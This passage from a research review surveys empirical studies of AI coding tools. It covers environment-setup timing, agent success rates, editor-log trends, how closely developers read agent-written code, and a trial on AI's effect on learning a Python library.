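Few studies isolate setup, and none discussed here timed developers with and without AI on the same kind of setup. Becker and colleagues had developers work in their own, already configured projects, and grouped environment work with Git under one label.

Most experimenters deliberately remove setup from their studies. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), participants spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with the coding agent OpenHands. They downloaded starter code, already had access to Copilot, and used OpenHands through a web page because installing an agent can be slow and difficult. Half an hour of installation would have left a participant only ten minutes for the programming that the researchers wanted to study.

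There is a statistical reason too. Suppose that programming time in an experiment varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and that setup time varies independently with a standard deviation of 20. Variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of

√(15² + 20²) = 25 minutes

The number of participants needed to detect a given difference grows in proportion to the variance, so leaving setup in would require about 2.8 times as many people (625 ÷ 225) to detect the same effect on programming. Preparing the environment in advance avoids this, but the experiment then provides no evidence about setup.

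*Echoes of AI* (2025) included setup in its task times. Participants worked on an unfamiliar Java project, and the researchers underestimated how much effort participants would put into configuring their preferred local environments. Setup trouble was one explanation for the wide spread in the results. Those who used AI had a 30.7% shorter median time on the first task, and participants' comments suggested that AI had made it easier to get started. But the researchers did not time setup separately, so it is unknown how much of the 30.7% came from setup. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) has the same limit, since its main outcome was total time on the task with or without AI features.

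In DORA's *State of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2025), more than 80% of respondents said AI had increased their productivity. The survey asked about AI use in 26 kinds of task, from writing new code to managing a calendar, but not in environment setup, so it doesn't show how developers use AI when installing packages.

### Engineers timed against an agent

Huang and colleagues come closest to a timed comparison. They had "several" senior engineers set up three Python projects manually and ran their agent on the same projects. The engineers chose a starting image (a ready-made system with a version of Python installed) based on each project's README, copied the code, and tried to run its tests.

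The engineers took 13.7 minutes on average and the agent took 31.3. About 89% of the tests passed in the engineers' environments and 92% in the agent's. The engineers rated the work 2.9 out of 5 for difficulty and 3.3 for effort, so these projects were not especially demanding.

The agent took more than twice as long, but it worked without help, so it could still save an engineer most of the 13.7 minutes. The saving depends on how long the engineer spends checking the result, which Huang and colleagues didn't measure. They compared the agent only with people working manually, not with developers who ask a chat assistant about an error message and run the commands themselves, as many would now.

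A second comparison added ten projects in four languages. Huang and colleagues measured success in Python by the share of tests that passed. For the other languages, they generally checked whether the project could be built.

| Language | Success, engineers | Success, agent | Minutes, engineers | Minutes, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 82% | 87% | 12.1 | 25.4 |
| Java | 20% | 40% | 6.8 | 18.4 |
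| Rust | 80% | 60% | 15.1 | 5.2 |
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 70% | 80% | 5.0 | 4.9 |

There are so few projects per language that a single one can reverse the result. The times are also hard to compare when success rates differ. The agent was three times as fast in Rust but succeeded less often, and the engineers' average time for Java may be short because they gave up early on projects that wouldn't build.

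### How often agents succeed

Researchers have tested agents on project setup far more often than they have timed people doing it. In March 2025, Eliseeva and colleagues reported that their best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, correctly set up 6.7% of 329 Python projects and 29.5% of 665 Java and Kotlin projects. These projects were harder than average because the researchers had first removed every project that a simple fixed script could handle. The agent in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) spent about 30 seconds per project but produced a correct environment for only 20% to 30% of them.

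By October 2026 the results were much better. In *Speculative Forking*, Shi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested their system, SpecBuild, on 334 tasks from 40 projects in nine languages. For each task, the system had to build an environment in which the relevant tests failed on the faulty code and passed once the researchers applied the known repair. With GPT-5.5 it succeeded on 58.4% of tasks and took 20.8 minutes on average. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded on 30.8%, so these figures will date quickly as models improve.

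Much of that time is spent waiting. On a database project called frostdb, an ordinary agent took 19.3 minutes to discover that the Go programming language was missing, and another 9.1 minutes to rerun the setup with Go installed. SpecBuild predicted the problem and prepared a repair while the first attempt was still running, and finished in 11.4 minutes. A developer doing the work by hand has to wait for the same downloads and builds or switch to something else.

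The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. In *HerAgent* (2026), an agent succeeded on 110 of 122 projects (90%) from an existing dataset, where success meant building the environment and running at least one set of tests. Huang and colleagues ran their own agent on a benchmark with the same origin, scored it by the share of tests that passed, and got 36%. The agents differ, so the criterion may not explain the whole gap, but getting a program to start is much easier than getting its tests to pass.

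For a developer, the worst outcome may be an environment that looks finished but doesn't work. SpecBuild with GPT-5.5 submitted an environment for 74.9% of tasks, and about one in five of those submissions didn't work. In the same comparison, RepoLaunch, an older system running on MiMo-v2.5-Pro, submitted one for 63.8% of tasks and was right on only 14.7%. Anyone relying on such a system has to check its work, which takes some understanding of what the project needs.

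Specialised systems may also perform better than the tools developers normally use. On 30 Python projects, Huang and colleagues' agent scored 76.7%, while Claude Code scored 33.2%. Their agent often failed because tests needed a database or online service it couldn't reach, or because system libraries were missing. It couldn't handle projects that need passwords or access keys from a person, or several services running together. Its pass rate was 65.4% on small projects and 4.8% on those with more than 5 MB of code, so developers joining a large, established system would probably still have to do much of the setup themselves.

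## Two years of editor logs from AI users and non-users

Sergeyuk and colleagues used activity logs from JetBrains code editors to compare 400 people who used the company's AI assistant with 400 who never did, from October 2022 to September 2024. Over time, the AI users typed more, deleted more and returned to the editor from other windows more often. But the logs don't record reading, and the developers chose whether to use AI.

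### How the researchers formed the groups

The logs contain about 152 million events from four editors, and they identify devices rather than people. Sergeyuk and colleagues started with devices that were active in both October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and October 2024. They classed a device as an AI user if JetBrains AI Assistant, which combines autocomplete, chat and code generation, was used on it at least once in every month from April to October 2024. Non-users were devices on which the assistant was never used in the two years. Devices with any other pattern of use belonged to neither group.

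Some of the 400 non-users probably used other AI tools, which could hide part of any real difference between the two groups. The researchers argue that anyone who wanted AI in the editor would have at least tried the built-in JetBrains assistant, which had a free trial. But of the 62 AI users who answered their survey, 42 used ChatGPT, 29 used GitHub Copilot and only 23 used the JetBrains assistant.

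The two groups also had different activity requirements. AI users had to open the editor in each of the last seven months, while non-users only had to appear in October 2022 and October 2024. The researchers entered a zero for any action missing from a month in between. People whose editor use was growing were therefore more likely to qualify as AI users, which could by itself make that group's counts rise faster.

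### Trends in the five signals

Sergeyuk and colleagues chose one logged action to stand for each of five aspects of work, and estimated how its monthly count changed.

| Logged action | What it stands for | AI users, change per month | Non-users, change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | Productivity | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions and undos | Code editing | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | Code quality (more sessions may mean more faults) | No significant trend | −0.46 |
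| Pastes from outside the editor | Code reuse | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | Context switching | +6.4 | −7.6 |

A paste counted as external if the developer had not first copied something inside the editor. The trends come from a regression that the researchers fitted separately to each action:

count = a + b × group + c × month + d × (group × month) + device + error

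If group is 1 for AI users and 0 for non-users, c is the non-users' monthly trend and c + d is the AI users' trend. For typing, c is 75 and d is 512. The device term gives each machine its own constant because some developers are consistently busier than others.

At these monthly rates, the average AI user typed about 13,500 more characters in the last month than in the first, or roughly 340 lines of 40 characters, while the average non-user typed about 1,700 more. Over the same period, AI users' returns to the editor rose by about 147 a month, or seven per working day, while non-users' returns fell by about 175 a month.

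The increase in typing is odd, since AI assistants are supposed to save typing. It is unclear from the signal's definition whether code inserted by the assistant counts as typed. If it doesn't, the AI users were writing more by hand in addition to what the AI wrote, and may have been taking on more programming.

### Survey answers beside the logs

The survey respondents were a different group from the developers in the logs. JetBrains invited 1,231 members of its research panel who had said they used AI. Of the 67 who completed the survey, five had not used AI for coding. The other 62 rated how their work had changed since they started using it.

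| Aspect of work | Increased | No change | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82.3% | 14.5% | 3.2% |
| Time spent coding | 14.5% | 29.0% | 56.5% |
| Code quality | 48.4% | 41.9% | 9.7% |
| Readability of code | 43.5% | 50.0% | 6.5% |
| Editing their own code | 43.5% | 50.0% | 6.5% |
| Using code from external sources | 37.1% | 43.5% | 19.4% |
| Context switching | 25.8% | 53.2% | 21.0% |

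The survey and the logs differ most clearly on context switching. Respondents were almost evenly split between reporting more of it and reporting less, while the AI users' logs show a rise. One architect said they had stopped switching contexts because they no longer googled things. Half of the respondents saw no change in how much they edited their code, although deletions among the logged AI users grew by about 100 a month.

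The survey answers and the logs disagree less than they seem to. Far more respondents said editing had increased than decreased, the same direction as in the logs. The fall in coding time is also consistent with the rise in typing, since people can type more characters in fewer hours. Seven extra window switches a day, added gradually over two years, would be hard to notice. To test how well developers perceive their own habits, researchers would have to survey the same people whose actions they log.

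### What the logs imply about reading

Returns to the editor, deletions and debugging are the logged actions most closely related to reading, but each has several possible explanations. A developer who leaves the editor may be reading an answer from ChatGPT, looking at documentation, testing the program in a browser or replying to a colleague. The logs record the number of returns, but not how long the developer was away or what they were looking at. More switching could mean more reading, or the same amount of reading in shorter stretches.

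Deletions may mean that developers read AI code critically and removed what they didn't want, or that they ran a suggestion, saw an error and undid it without reading it. Deletion counts also don't measure how much code developers removed, because one keystroke can delete a single character or a selected page.

Debugging is the most interesting of the three, because stepping through a running program is a way to work out what it does. Both groups started fewer debugging sessions per character typed. AI users typed more while their debugging stayed flat, and non-users debugged less. Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that AI users may have caught errors earlier, but these users may just as well have investigated less or asked an AI to explain the fault.

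Minelli and colleagues inferred from pauses that comprehension took 70% of developers' time before AI. Sergeyuk and colleagues' original events had timestamps, so researchers could perhaps have looked for similar pauses. But Sergeyuk and colleagues added up the events by month, which removes the pauses, and confidentiality agreements prevent them from releasing the raw logs.

### Why the differences between groups are not effects of AI

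People who choose to use a new tool usually differ from those who don't, a problem called selection bias. They may be keener programmers, have more code to write or work for employers who encourage AI. Sergeyuk and colleagues found that the AI users in their study did more of almost everything in the editor, but they acknowledge that these developers may have been very active before they started using AI.

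The regression accounts for AI users being busier from the start, but not for them getting busier for reasons unrelated to AI. Attributing the 512 extra characters a month to AI therefore requires assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The trend also doesn't show whether AI users' behaviour changed when they adopted the assistant, because it covers all 24 months, while the rule defining AI users covered only the last seven.

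The main takeaway of JetBrains' *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) is that AI "redistributes and reshapes developers' workflows". This is a causal claim that the study's design can't support, and the researchers say they were looking for patterns, not causal effects.

In *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) followed 25 Copilot users and 14 non-users at a large public-sector organisation for two years. The Copilot users were consistently more active than the non-users, even before they had Copilot. Anyone who compared the groups only after adoption would have attributed this existing gap to the tool.

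Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found the same tendency among Microsoft engineers who gained access to GitHub's command-line agent. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none, and 31% higher odds of continuing to use it after trying it. Colleagues mattered even more, as the odds of trying the agent were about three times as high for engineers in parts of the company where more than a quarter of their peers already used it.

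They also reduced the bias without a randomised trial. They used the output of engineers who never adopted an agent to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without one, and estimated that adopters merged 24% more than that. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, when there should have been no effect, and found a change of −1.1%, well within the margin of error.

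They also compared each engineer's weeks with and without an agent, so that lasting differences between people couldn't distort the result. Some bias can remain, because an engineer may use an agent more in weeks when the work suits it. JetBrains could have similarly compared each developer's months before and after first using its assistant.

### Engineers' estimates of their own time

Surveys can ask about activities that editor logs miss. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Respondents rated how using AI changed the time they spent on six tasks, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more). In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said more. The table shows average ratings from the 88 people whose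 answers the researchers could compare over time.

| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring (restructuring existing code) | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |

None of the six changes was statistically significant. Vella and Blincoe then averaged the first three tasks into a "creation" score and the last three into a "verification" score. The gap between the two grew from 0.26 to 0.53, a statistically significant increase, which they describe as a shift from creation to verification. The shift is modest. On average, engineers rated the time they spent reviewing code only just above "about the same" as without AI, and testing still took less time than before.

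Reading code wasn't one of the six tasks, but it came up in the comments. One engineer described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way", and another found AI helpful for explaining old code. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers may not think of judging an AI's suggestion as code review, because they do it while they are still writing. If so, the time they spend reading generated code may be missing from all six ratings. The researchers propose a new category, "supervisory engineering work", for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it.

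These ratings are also perceptions, and METR's developers were badly wrong about how AI affected their speed. Selection bias is a problem too. The questionnaires went only to people who were still using AI, so the results exclude engineers who had given up on the tools, perhaps because checking the code took too long. In addition, 40% of those who qualified in October were missing from the matched group in April.

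### Activities during a 25-minute task

In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did include reading as an activity. They gave 76 participants, most of them students, 25 minutes to write either a Python program that managed projects on GitHub or a Java program that used a database. Sixty-two could use any AI tool they liked and 14 could use none. Afterwards, participants watched their screen recordings, divided them into about 20 intervals and labelled what they had been doing in each.

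The share of intervals that participants labelled "reading and comprehension" was 14.6 percentage points lower with AI. The share in which they used a search engine was 24.6 points lower, and the share in which they ran the code was 9.6 points higher. AI users often pasted in generated code, ran it and moved on if it worked, without trying to understand it. One said they felt guilty, as if they "didn't learn anything".

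Wu and colleagues infer that AI reduced the time spent on deep reading, but they counted intervals, not minutes. Someone who reads for ten minutes without a break and then runs the program ten times for a few seconds each could record one reading interval out of eleven, even though they spent most of that time reading.

Thirty-two of the 62 participants with AI attempted every part of their task and ten got everything right, while none of the 14 without AI reached the end. Some of the difference in reading may therefore reflect how far each group had got when time ran out, since people still working out how to connect to a database have little code to run and a lot of documentation to read.

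The groups were also not randomly assigned. Wu and colleagues wanted to see everyone work in their usual way, so they put people who had rarely or never used AI for programming in the group without it. These 14 people may have read more because of who they were rather than because they worked without AI, and they were too few to show how much people like them normally vary.

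## How much code developers read when an agent writes it

Developers who use coding agents can build software without reading the code. For *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers using agents, then asked them to explain what they had built. Most hardly opened the source code, but most could explain the result reasonably well.

### Ten developers on an unfamiliar codebase

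The sessions took place in March 2026. All ten developers had at least three years of professional experience with the kind of web application used in the sessions, and all used AI coding tools every day. They worked with GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a private application for tracking golf rounds and competitions. It had about 67,000 lines of code in 363 files, and none of the developers had seen it before.

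Developers had up to two hours and 15 minutes to build a form with several tabs for setting up a tournament. The researchers split the work into six tasks with 136 automated tests in total. Developers could run the tests but not read them, and they had to pass all the tests for one task before starting the next.

Two researchers labelled each moment of the recordings with exactly one of fourteen developer states. In six of them the developer was looking at the task instructions, source code, web pages, the running application, the browser's developer tools or Copilot's reply. The other eight were writing a prompt, writing code, testing on the command line, configuring the agent, monitoring the agent, reviewing its output, talking to the experimenter and doing nothing visible.

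"Viewing code" meant browsing, searching or reading source files. "Monitoring" meant watching the agent read files, make edits and run commands, and "reviewing output" meant inspecting its changes before accepting or rejecting them. Code can be on the screen in any of these states, and also while a developer reads Copilot's reply, which may include a preview of an edit. A developer with a low figure for viewing code may therefore still have seen plenty of it.

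To measure understanding, an interviewer asked developers after each task how they had worked with Copilot and how the solution worked. The first answer earned up to 3 points and the second up to 4. Three language models graded every answer, and the majority decided the score. They compared each explanation of the solution with the developer's submitted code, so a description of how such a feature usually works could still lose points. A developer who got a central mechanism wrong, such as what triggers the behaviour, received 1 point out of 4, while one who correctly explained several mechanisms and much of the change received 4. Only the first two tasks counted, because some developers got no further. The maximum score was therefore 2 × (3 + 4) = 14.

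Qiao and colleagues then sorted the developers into four groups, based on whether they were in the top or bottom half of the sample for tests passed and for understanding.

| Group | Developers | Tests passed (of 136) | Understanding (of 14) | Time viewing code | Time monitoring the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tests, high understanding | 4 | 104.5 | 10.8 | 1.5% | 24.7% |
| Many tests, low understanding | 1 | 112 | 0 | Very little | 11.7% |
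| Few tests, high understanding | 1 | 31 | 10 | 0.7% | 38.0% |
| Few tests, low understanding | 4 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 7.7%, mostly one person | 11.3% |

The four developers who did well on both measures viewed source files for 1.5% of the time, or about two minutes of a full session. They spent about 33 minutes watching the agent. The developers who did poorly on both measures viewed more code and also reviewed more of the agent's output than any other group. They may have read more because they were stuck, or they may have read the changes without understanding them.

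Monitoring the agent had a clearer link to understanding. The five developers with high scores spent 16 percentage points more of their time on it than the five with low scores. But one person can change the average a lot in such a small sample. One of the four strongest developers monitored the agent for 39.6% of the session, while the other three averaged just under 20%. The researchers also warn that monitoring time can overstate attention, because people may leave a window open while looking elsewhere.

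The labels "high" and "low" also exaggerate the differences. Anyone with 10 points or more went into a high group, so the four "low" developers who averaged 8.5 must each have scored between 7 and 9. Nine of the ten developers earned at least half the points, and the one with 31 tests would have been labeled "low" if they had scored one point less.

The exception scored 0 after passing 112 tests, exactly the number in the first four tasks, and told the interviewer, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." This developer rarely reviewed the agent's output and asked the agent to check its own work in 29.5% of prompts, a higher share than in any other group. The four developers who did poorly on both measures also asked for many checks, and they and the exception spent less time running tests on the command line than the others. The score of 0 is surprising because the graders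 gave a point for naming any action taken on the task, and this developer had directed an agent through four tasks. The answers must have been very short, and the developer probably knew more than they showed.

The others had barely opened the code they explained, but they had other sources of information. They could follow the agent's work as it happened and read its replies. They also had a written description of what each tab should do, documentation for the existing server, and years of experience with similar applications. The interviewer asked how the solution worked, which someone can often answer from this kind of information. Finding a planted bug or predicting the effect of a changed line would have been a harder test of whether they understood the details.

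### Students with a chat assistant and with an agent

Everyone in that study used an agent, so it can't show whether they would have read more with a different tool. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 11 students. Each worked for 20 minutes with a chat assistant, GitHub Copilot Chat, and for 20 minutes with Cursor's agent. In one session they added features to their own project, and in the other they built a form in an unfamiliar private speedgolf application. The pairing of tool and project was random.

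The researchers divided each session into interaction cycles. A cycle covers what a student did to check the AI's work between one visit to the prompt box and the next, such as reading the AI's output, reading code or looking at the running application. If a student sent a prompt, tried the application and wrote another prompt, that cycle contained no code reading. The students also wore electrode headsets, which the researchers used to estimate cognitive load.

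| Measure | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles with code reading, own project | 73% | 29% |
| Cycles with code reading, speedgolf application | 62% | 34% |
| Cognitive load, own project | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Cognitive load, speedgolf application | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Each student used only one tool on their own project, so the 73% comes from six students and the 29% from the other five. Schutz and colleagues also compared each student's two sessions and found a large drop in code reading with the agent (p = 0.006). Students more often looked at the running application instead, in 83% of cycles with the agent compared with 47% with the chat assistant. They asked how the code worked in almost a quarter of prompts to the chat assistant, but in none of the 29 prompts to the agent on their own projects.

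The labels probably widen the gap in code reading, because "reading code" included navigating between files, and a student using the chat assistant often has to find the right file just to apply a change. Reading a diff counted as reading the AI's output, not as reading code, so students may also have seen code in the 71% of cycles that had no "reading code" label. The 29% is a share of cycles, not of time.

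For cognitive load, the researchers used the ratio of two kinds of brain wave: theta waves at the front of the head and alpha waves further back. This ratio tends to rise when a task demands more working memory. They compared it with the same person's ratio at rest:

load = ln(ratio while working ÷ ratio at rest)

A load of 0 is the resting level. On students' own projects, load was 0.94 with the agent and 0.67 with the chat assistant, meaning the ratio was about 2.6 times its resting level with the agent and about 2.0 times with the chat assistant. Load was higher with the agent on both kinds of project, although people commonly believe that delegating makes work less taxing. The difference between the tools was largest while students wrote prompts or looked at the application, and much smaller while they read code.

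This evidence is weak. The headset recorded no usable signal in two of the agent sessions on students' own projects, so the 0.94 comes from only three students, and the researchers ran no statistical test on load. The six students who used the chat assistant on their own project and the agent on the speedgolf application had a lower load with the agent (0.49 against 0.67). Load was generally higher on students' own projects, which could explain this difference, but then the evidence against the agent depends on comparing different students.

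Most of the 20 students in *Code with Me or for Me?* reported the opposite, saying that the agent OpenHands took less mental effort than GitHub Copilot. The students rarely wrote to the agent about setting up the environment, which took a good deal of their time with Copilot. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, a preference just short of statistical significance. The students' reports of effort and the brain-wave results may both be right, because a person can find a tool easier overall and still have bursts of effort.

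Schutz and colleagues didn't test whether their students understood the code, but they cite an experiment in which students who built a website with an agent understood it less well than those who used a chatbot.

### Professionals working on their own tasks

Some studies suggest that professionals read much more of what an agent writes than people in a 20-minute experiment, who don't have to answer for the code afterwards as professionals usually do. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of experience and surveyed 99 others for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which a developer tells an AI what they want and accepts the result without carefully reviewing it.

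The 13 developers chose their own tasks, eight of them from their jobs, and each worked for 45 minutes while thinking aloud. Nine worked within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code. They watched what the agent decided and tested the result, and two of them rejected packages the agent tried to install. The thirteenth wrote his own code and used the agent to explain the system's architecture.

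These developers also gave the agent little to do at once, asking for a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Even the two whose plans ran to about 70 steps never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Small steps produce small diffs, which are easier to read in full.

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft employees use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had already contributed to. The developers sent 269 prompts and followed the agent's work live for 84% of them. For 23%, they did no further checking of diffs or explanations. When the agent had changed code, they reviewed the diff 67% of the time and read its written explanation 31% of the time.

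Developers used an average of 8.2 prompts per issue, and about half of their requests for code changes corrected something the agent had already done. Someone who can see from the running program that a change is wrong has little reason to study the diff before asking for another attempt, so the 67% doesn't mean that a third of the finished code went unread.

Developers who split an issue into smaller requests also read existing code more often, on 15 of 18 issues compared with 9 of 15 for those who began by giving the agent the whole issue. They may have needed to read more to decide how to divide the work, or complicated issues may have led them both to divide the work and to read more.

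Researchers watched both groups of professionals and asked them to think aloud, which may have made the developers read more carefully than usual. Most of the Microsoft developers were also new to Cursor and may have followed the agent closely out of curiosity. The agents and their underlying models have improved since, and developers may be less inclined to watch every step of an agent that usually gets things right.

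### What professionals say about their reviewing

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, and nearly all 17 used agents several times a week. They rarely watched an agent while it worked and mostly checked the result afterwards. The researchers think the developers rarely watched because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly.

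How thoroughly developers checked the agent's code depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line in serious projects because colleagues made decisions that relied on that developer's understanding of the code. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. When checking everything took too long, some judged the agent's plan instead of its code, skimmed its summary or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

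Reading every line didn't guarantee understanding either. One developer who shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, reviewed all of the code and said the lines "looked legit". Someone new to a language can notice a strange name or an obvious gap, but may miss a mistake that an experienced programmer would see immediately.

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, half of them daily (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The researchers asked them to think about the past month or their most recent typical month.

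| Survey answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Compare the agent's output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect diffs | 56% |
| Focus on understanding the approach behind a change | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 52% |
| Agree that line-by-line review can't keep up with the agent's code | 69% |
| Sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long | 50% |
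| Find it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they didn't write | 59% |

Developers picked their review methods from a list, so the 56% doesn't measure how much of each diff they read. Those who didn't choose diffs may have read the code in their editor. The 69% agreed with a statement about whether line-by-line review is workable, but they may not have given it up themselves. At least a fifth of respondents must have both agreed with that statement and said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, since the two shares add up to well over 100%.

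Half the developers admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand. This is probably the most reliable answer in the table, because people tend to exaggerate habits that make them look professional, and this habit doesn't. But that half includes anyone who has done it once or twice as well as those who do it every day.

Of the same developers, 83% reported that agents lightened their workload and 72% that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks took. Half agreed that their workload had fallen and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The electrode readings and the students' answers in *Code with Me or for Me?* gave opposite results on effort, but many professionals have less work to do and also find a good part of what remains hard.

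Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions, excluding 251 for suspiciously fast completion and others as bots, duplicates or incomplete answers. These exclusions make the sample cleaner, but like Vella and Blincoe's, it leaves out developers who had given up on the tools.

### Why the figures differ

Familiarity with the code explains some of the difference between the developers who spent 1.5% of session time reading code and the nine who all reviewed every change. Qiao and colleagues' participants were experienced, but they were new to the codebase, would not be responsible for it later and had 136 ready-made tests for checking whether they had succeeded. The three people Huang and colleagues observed on unfamiliar tasks similarly checked what the program did without necessarily reading the code. Developers who know a project can also review a change faster.

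The studies also measure reading differently. A developer who reviews every diff in a few seconds would count as a careful reviewer in one study but would spend almost no time "viewing code" in another. In Becker and colleagues' study, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, although 75% said they read every line of the AI code they used. No study here measured time spent, changes opened and lines read for the same people.

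The observations of professionals and the surveys are more likely to overstate than understate how carefully developers read agents' code, because being watched and wanting to look professional both raise the figures for reviewing. The screen recordings of ten developers are more likely to understate it, because reading a diff or an edit preview didn't count as viewing code. The true level is probably between these figures. Most professionals probably look at most of the changes to code they are responsible for, but many don't read every line.

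Logs from ordinary work avoid the effect of an observer and cover far more people. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises two such studies. Tang and colleagues studied 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot and found that developers handed some comprehension and validation to the agent. Baumann and colleagues studied 6,000 sessions with command-line agents and found that only 44% of the code the agents wrote survived into the final version. Somebody must have found fault with much of the rest or asked for something different, but they could have found the faults by running the program. Like the JetBrains logs, these logs can't show whether anyone read the code.

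Recordings and logs of agent sessions also leave out the work developers do themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. If they read most closely on those tasks, studies of agent sessions will underestimate how much code they read over a whole week.

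## Learning an unfamiliar library with AI help

Logs and recordings show what developers looked at, but measuring what they learned requires a test. In two experiments, people wrote programs with or without an AI assistant and then answered questions without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied developers learning a new library, and *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) studied first-year students doing exercises in C. In both experiments, the people who had used AI scored lower.

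### Learning a skill and understanding a piece of code

Program comprehension is understanding a particular piece of code, while learning changes what someone can do with code they haven't seen yet. A developer who works out why a program freezes has understood that program, and if they spot the same fault in a different program a month later, they have also learned something. An expert can understand a new file without learning anything from it, and a student can remember what a command does after forgetting how last week's assignment used it.

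*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) also separates learning, which has to last and carry over to new problems, from performance, which is how well someone does a task at the time.

Shen and Tamkin mostly measured learning. Their quiz asked about the library in general, not the programs participants had just written, but participants took it immediately after the task, so it can't show whether the knowledge lasted. Bergh and Vassar mixed general programming questions with questions about the students' own solutions, which the students could no longer see. Their scores therefore combine learning, comprehension and memory for particular lines. Oertel and colleagues showed participants their code during the test. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested students on games they had built and describes a pre-test of general web programming that would let later studies measure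 learning separately.

### The Trio trial

Shen and Tamkin did their study in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose Trio, a Python library that lets a program keep several tasks going at once, such as answering one user while waiting for another user's data. Trio does a similar job to Python's built-in asyncio but has concepts of its own.

The study's 52 participants came from a crowd-work platform and were paid $150 each. All had used Python for more than a year and used it at least weekly, and none had used Trio. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior engineers, but 29 reported at least seven years of coding, and nearly three quarters had used asyncio, another Python library for the same kind of programming.

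After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. They wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The instructions explained the Trio concepts they needed, and everyone could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. The researchers warned everyone about the quiz but told them to work as fast as they could.

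Participants took the quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered concepts, code reading and debugging. The researchers left out code-writing questions because a web search or an AI can easily fix syntax errors.

In the first of two pilot studies on another platform, 35% of the control group used AI despite being told not to. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings.

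### Seventeen points, or a quarter

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, so the AI group scored 17 percentage points, or about 25%, lower. Anthropic's summary says the AI group "scored 17% lower", which would be a score of about 56%. The technology news site InfoQ (2026), Fan, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on competitive programmers, repeated the 17% figure.

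The exact gap is a little uncertain. Shen and Tamkin also report it as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points, and Anthropic's chart shows the control group scoring closer to 65%. On those figures, too, the AI group scored a little under a quarter lower than the control group.

The loss of learning could be larger than a quarter, because nobody took the Trio quiz before the tasks. If an experienced Python programmer could score 30% without ever having used Trio (an invented figure), the control group would have gained 37 points and the AI group 20, or nearly 50% less. *HelpCoach* (2026), a study of people learning the web framework Vue.js, avoided this problem by giving the same knowledge test before and after the programming.

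To compare the gap with the ordinary variation between people, Shen and Tamkin calculated Cohen's d:

d = (mean without AI − mean with AI) ÷ standard deviation

The control group outscored the AI group by 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the assistant had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred trials (p = 0.010). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person from the control group would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the trial is good evidence that the assistant lowered scores but gives only a rough estimate of how much.

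### Errors and debugging questions

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so the result is tentative. They suggest that both groups read similar amounts of code, but the control group ran into more errors and learned from fixing them. The median participant encountered three errors in the control group and one in the AI group.

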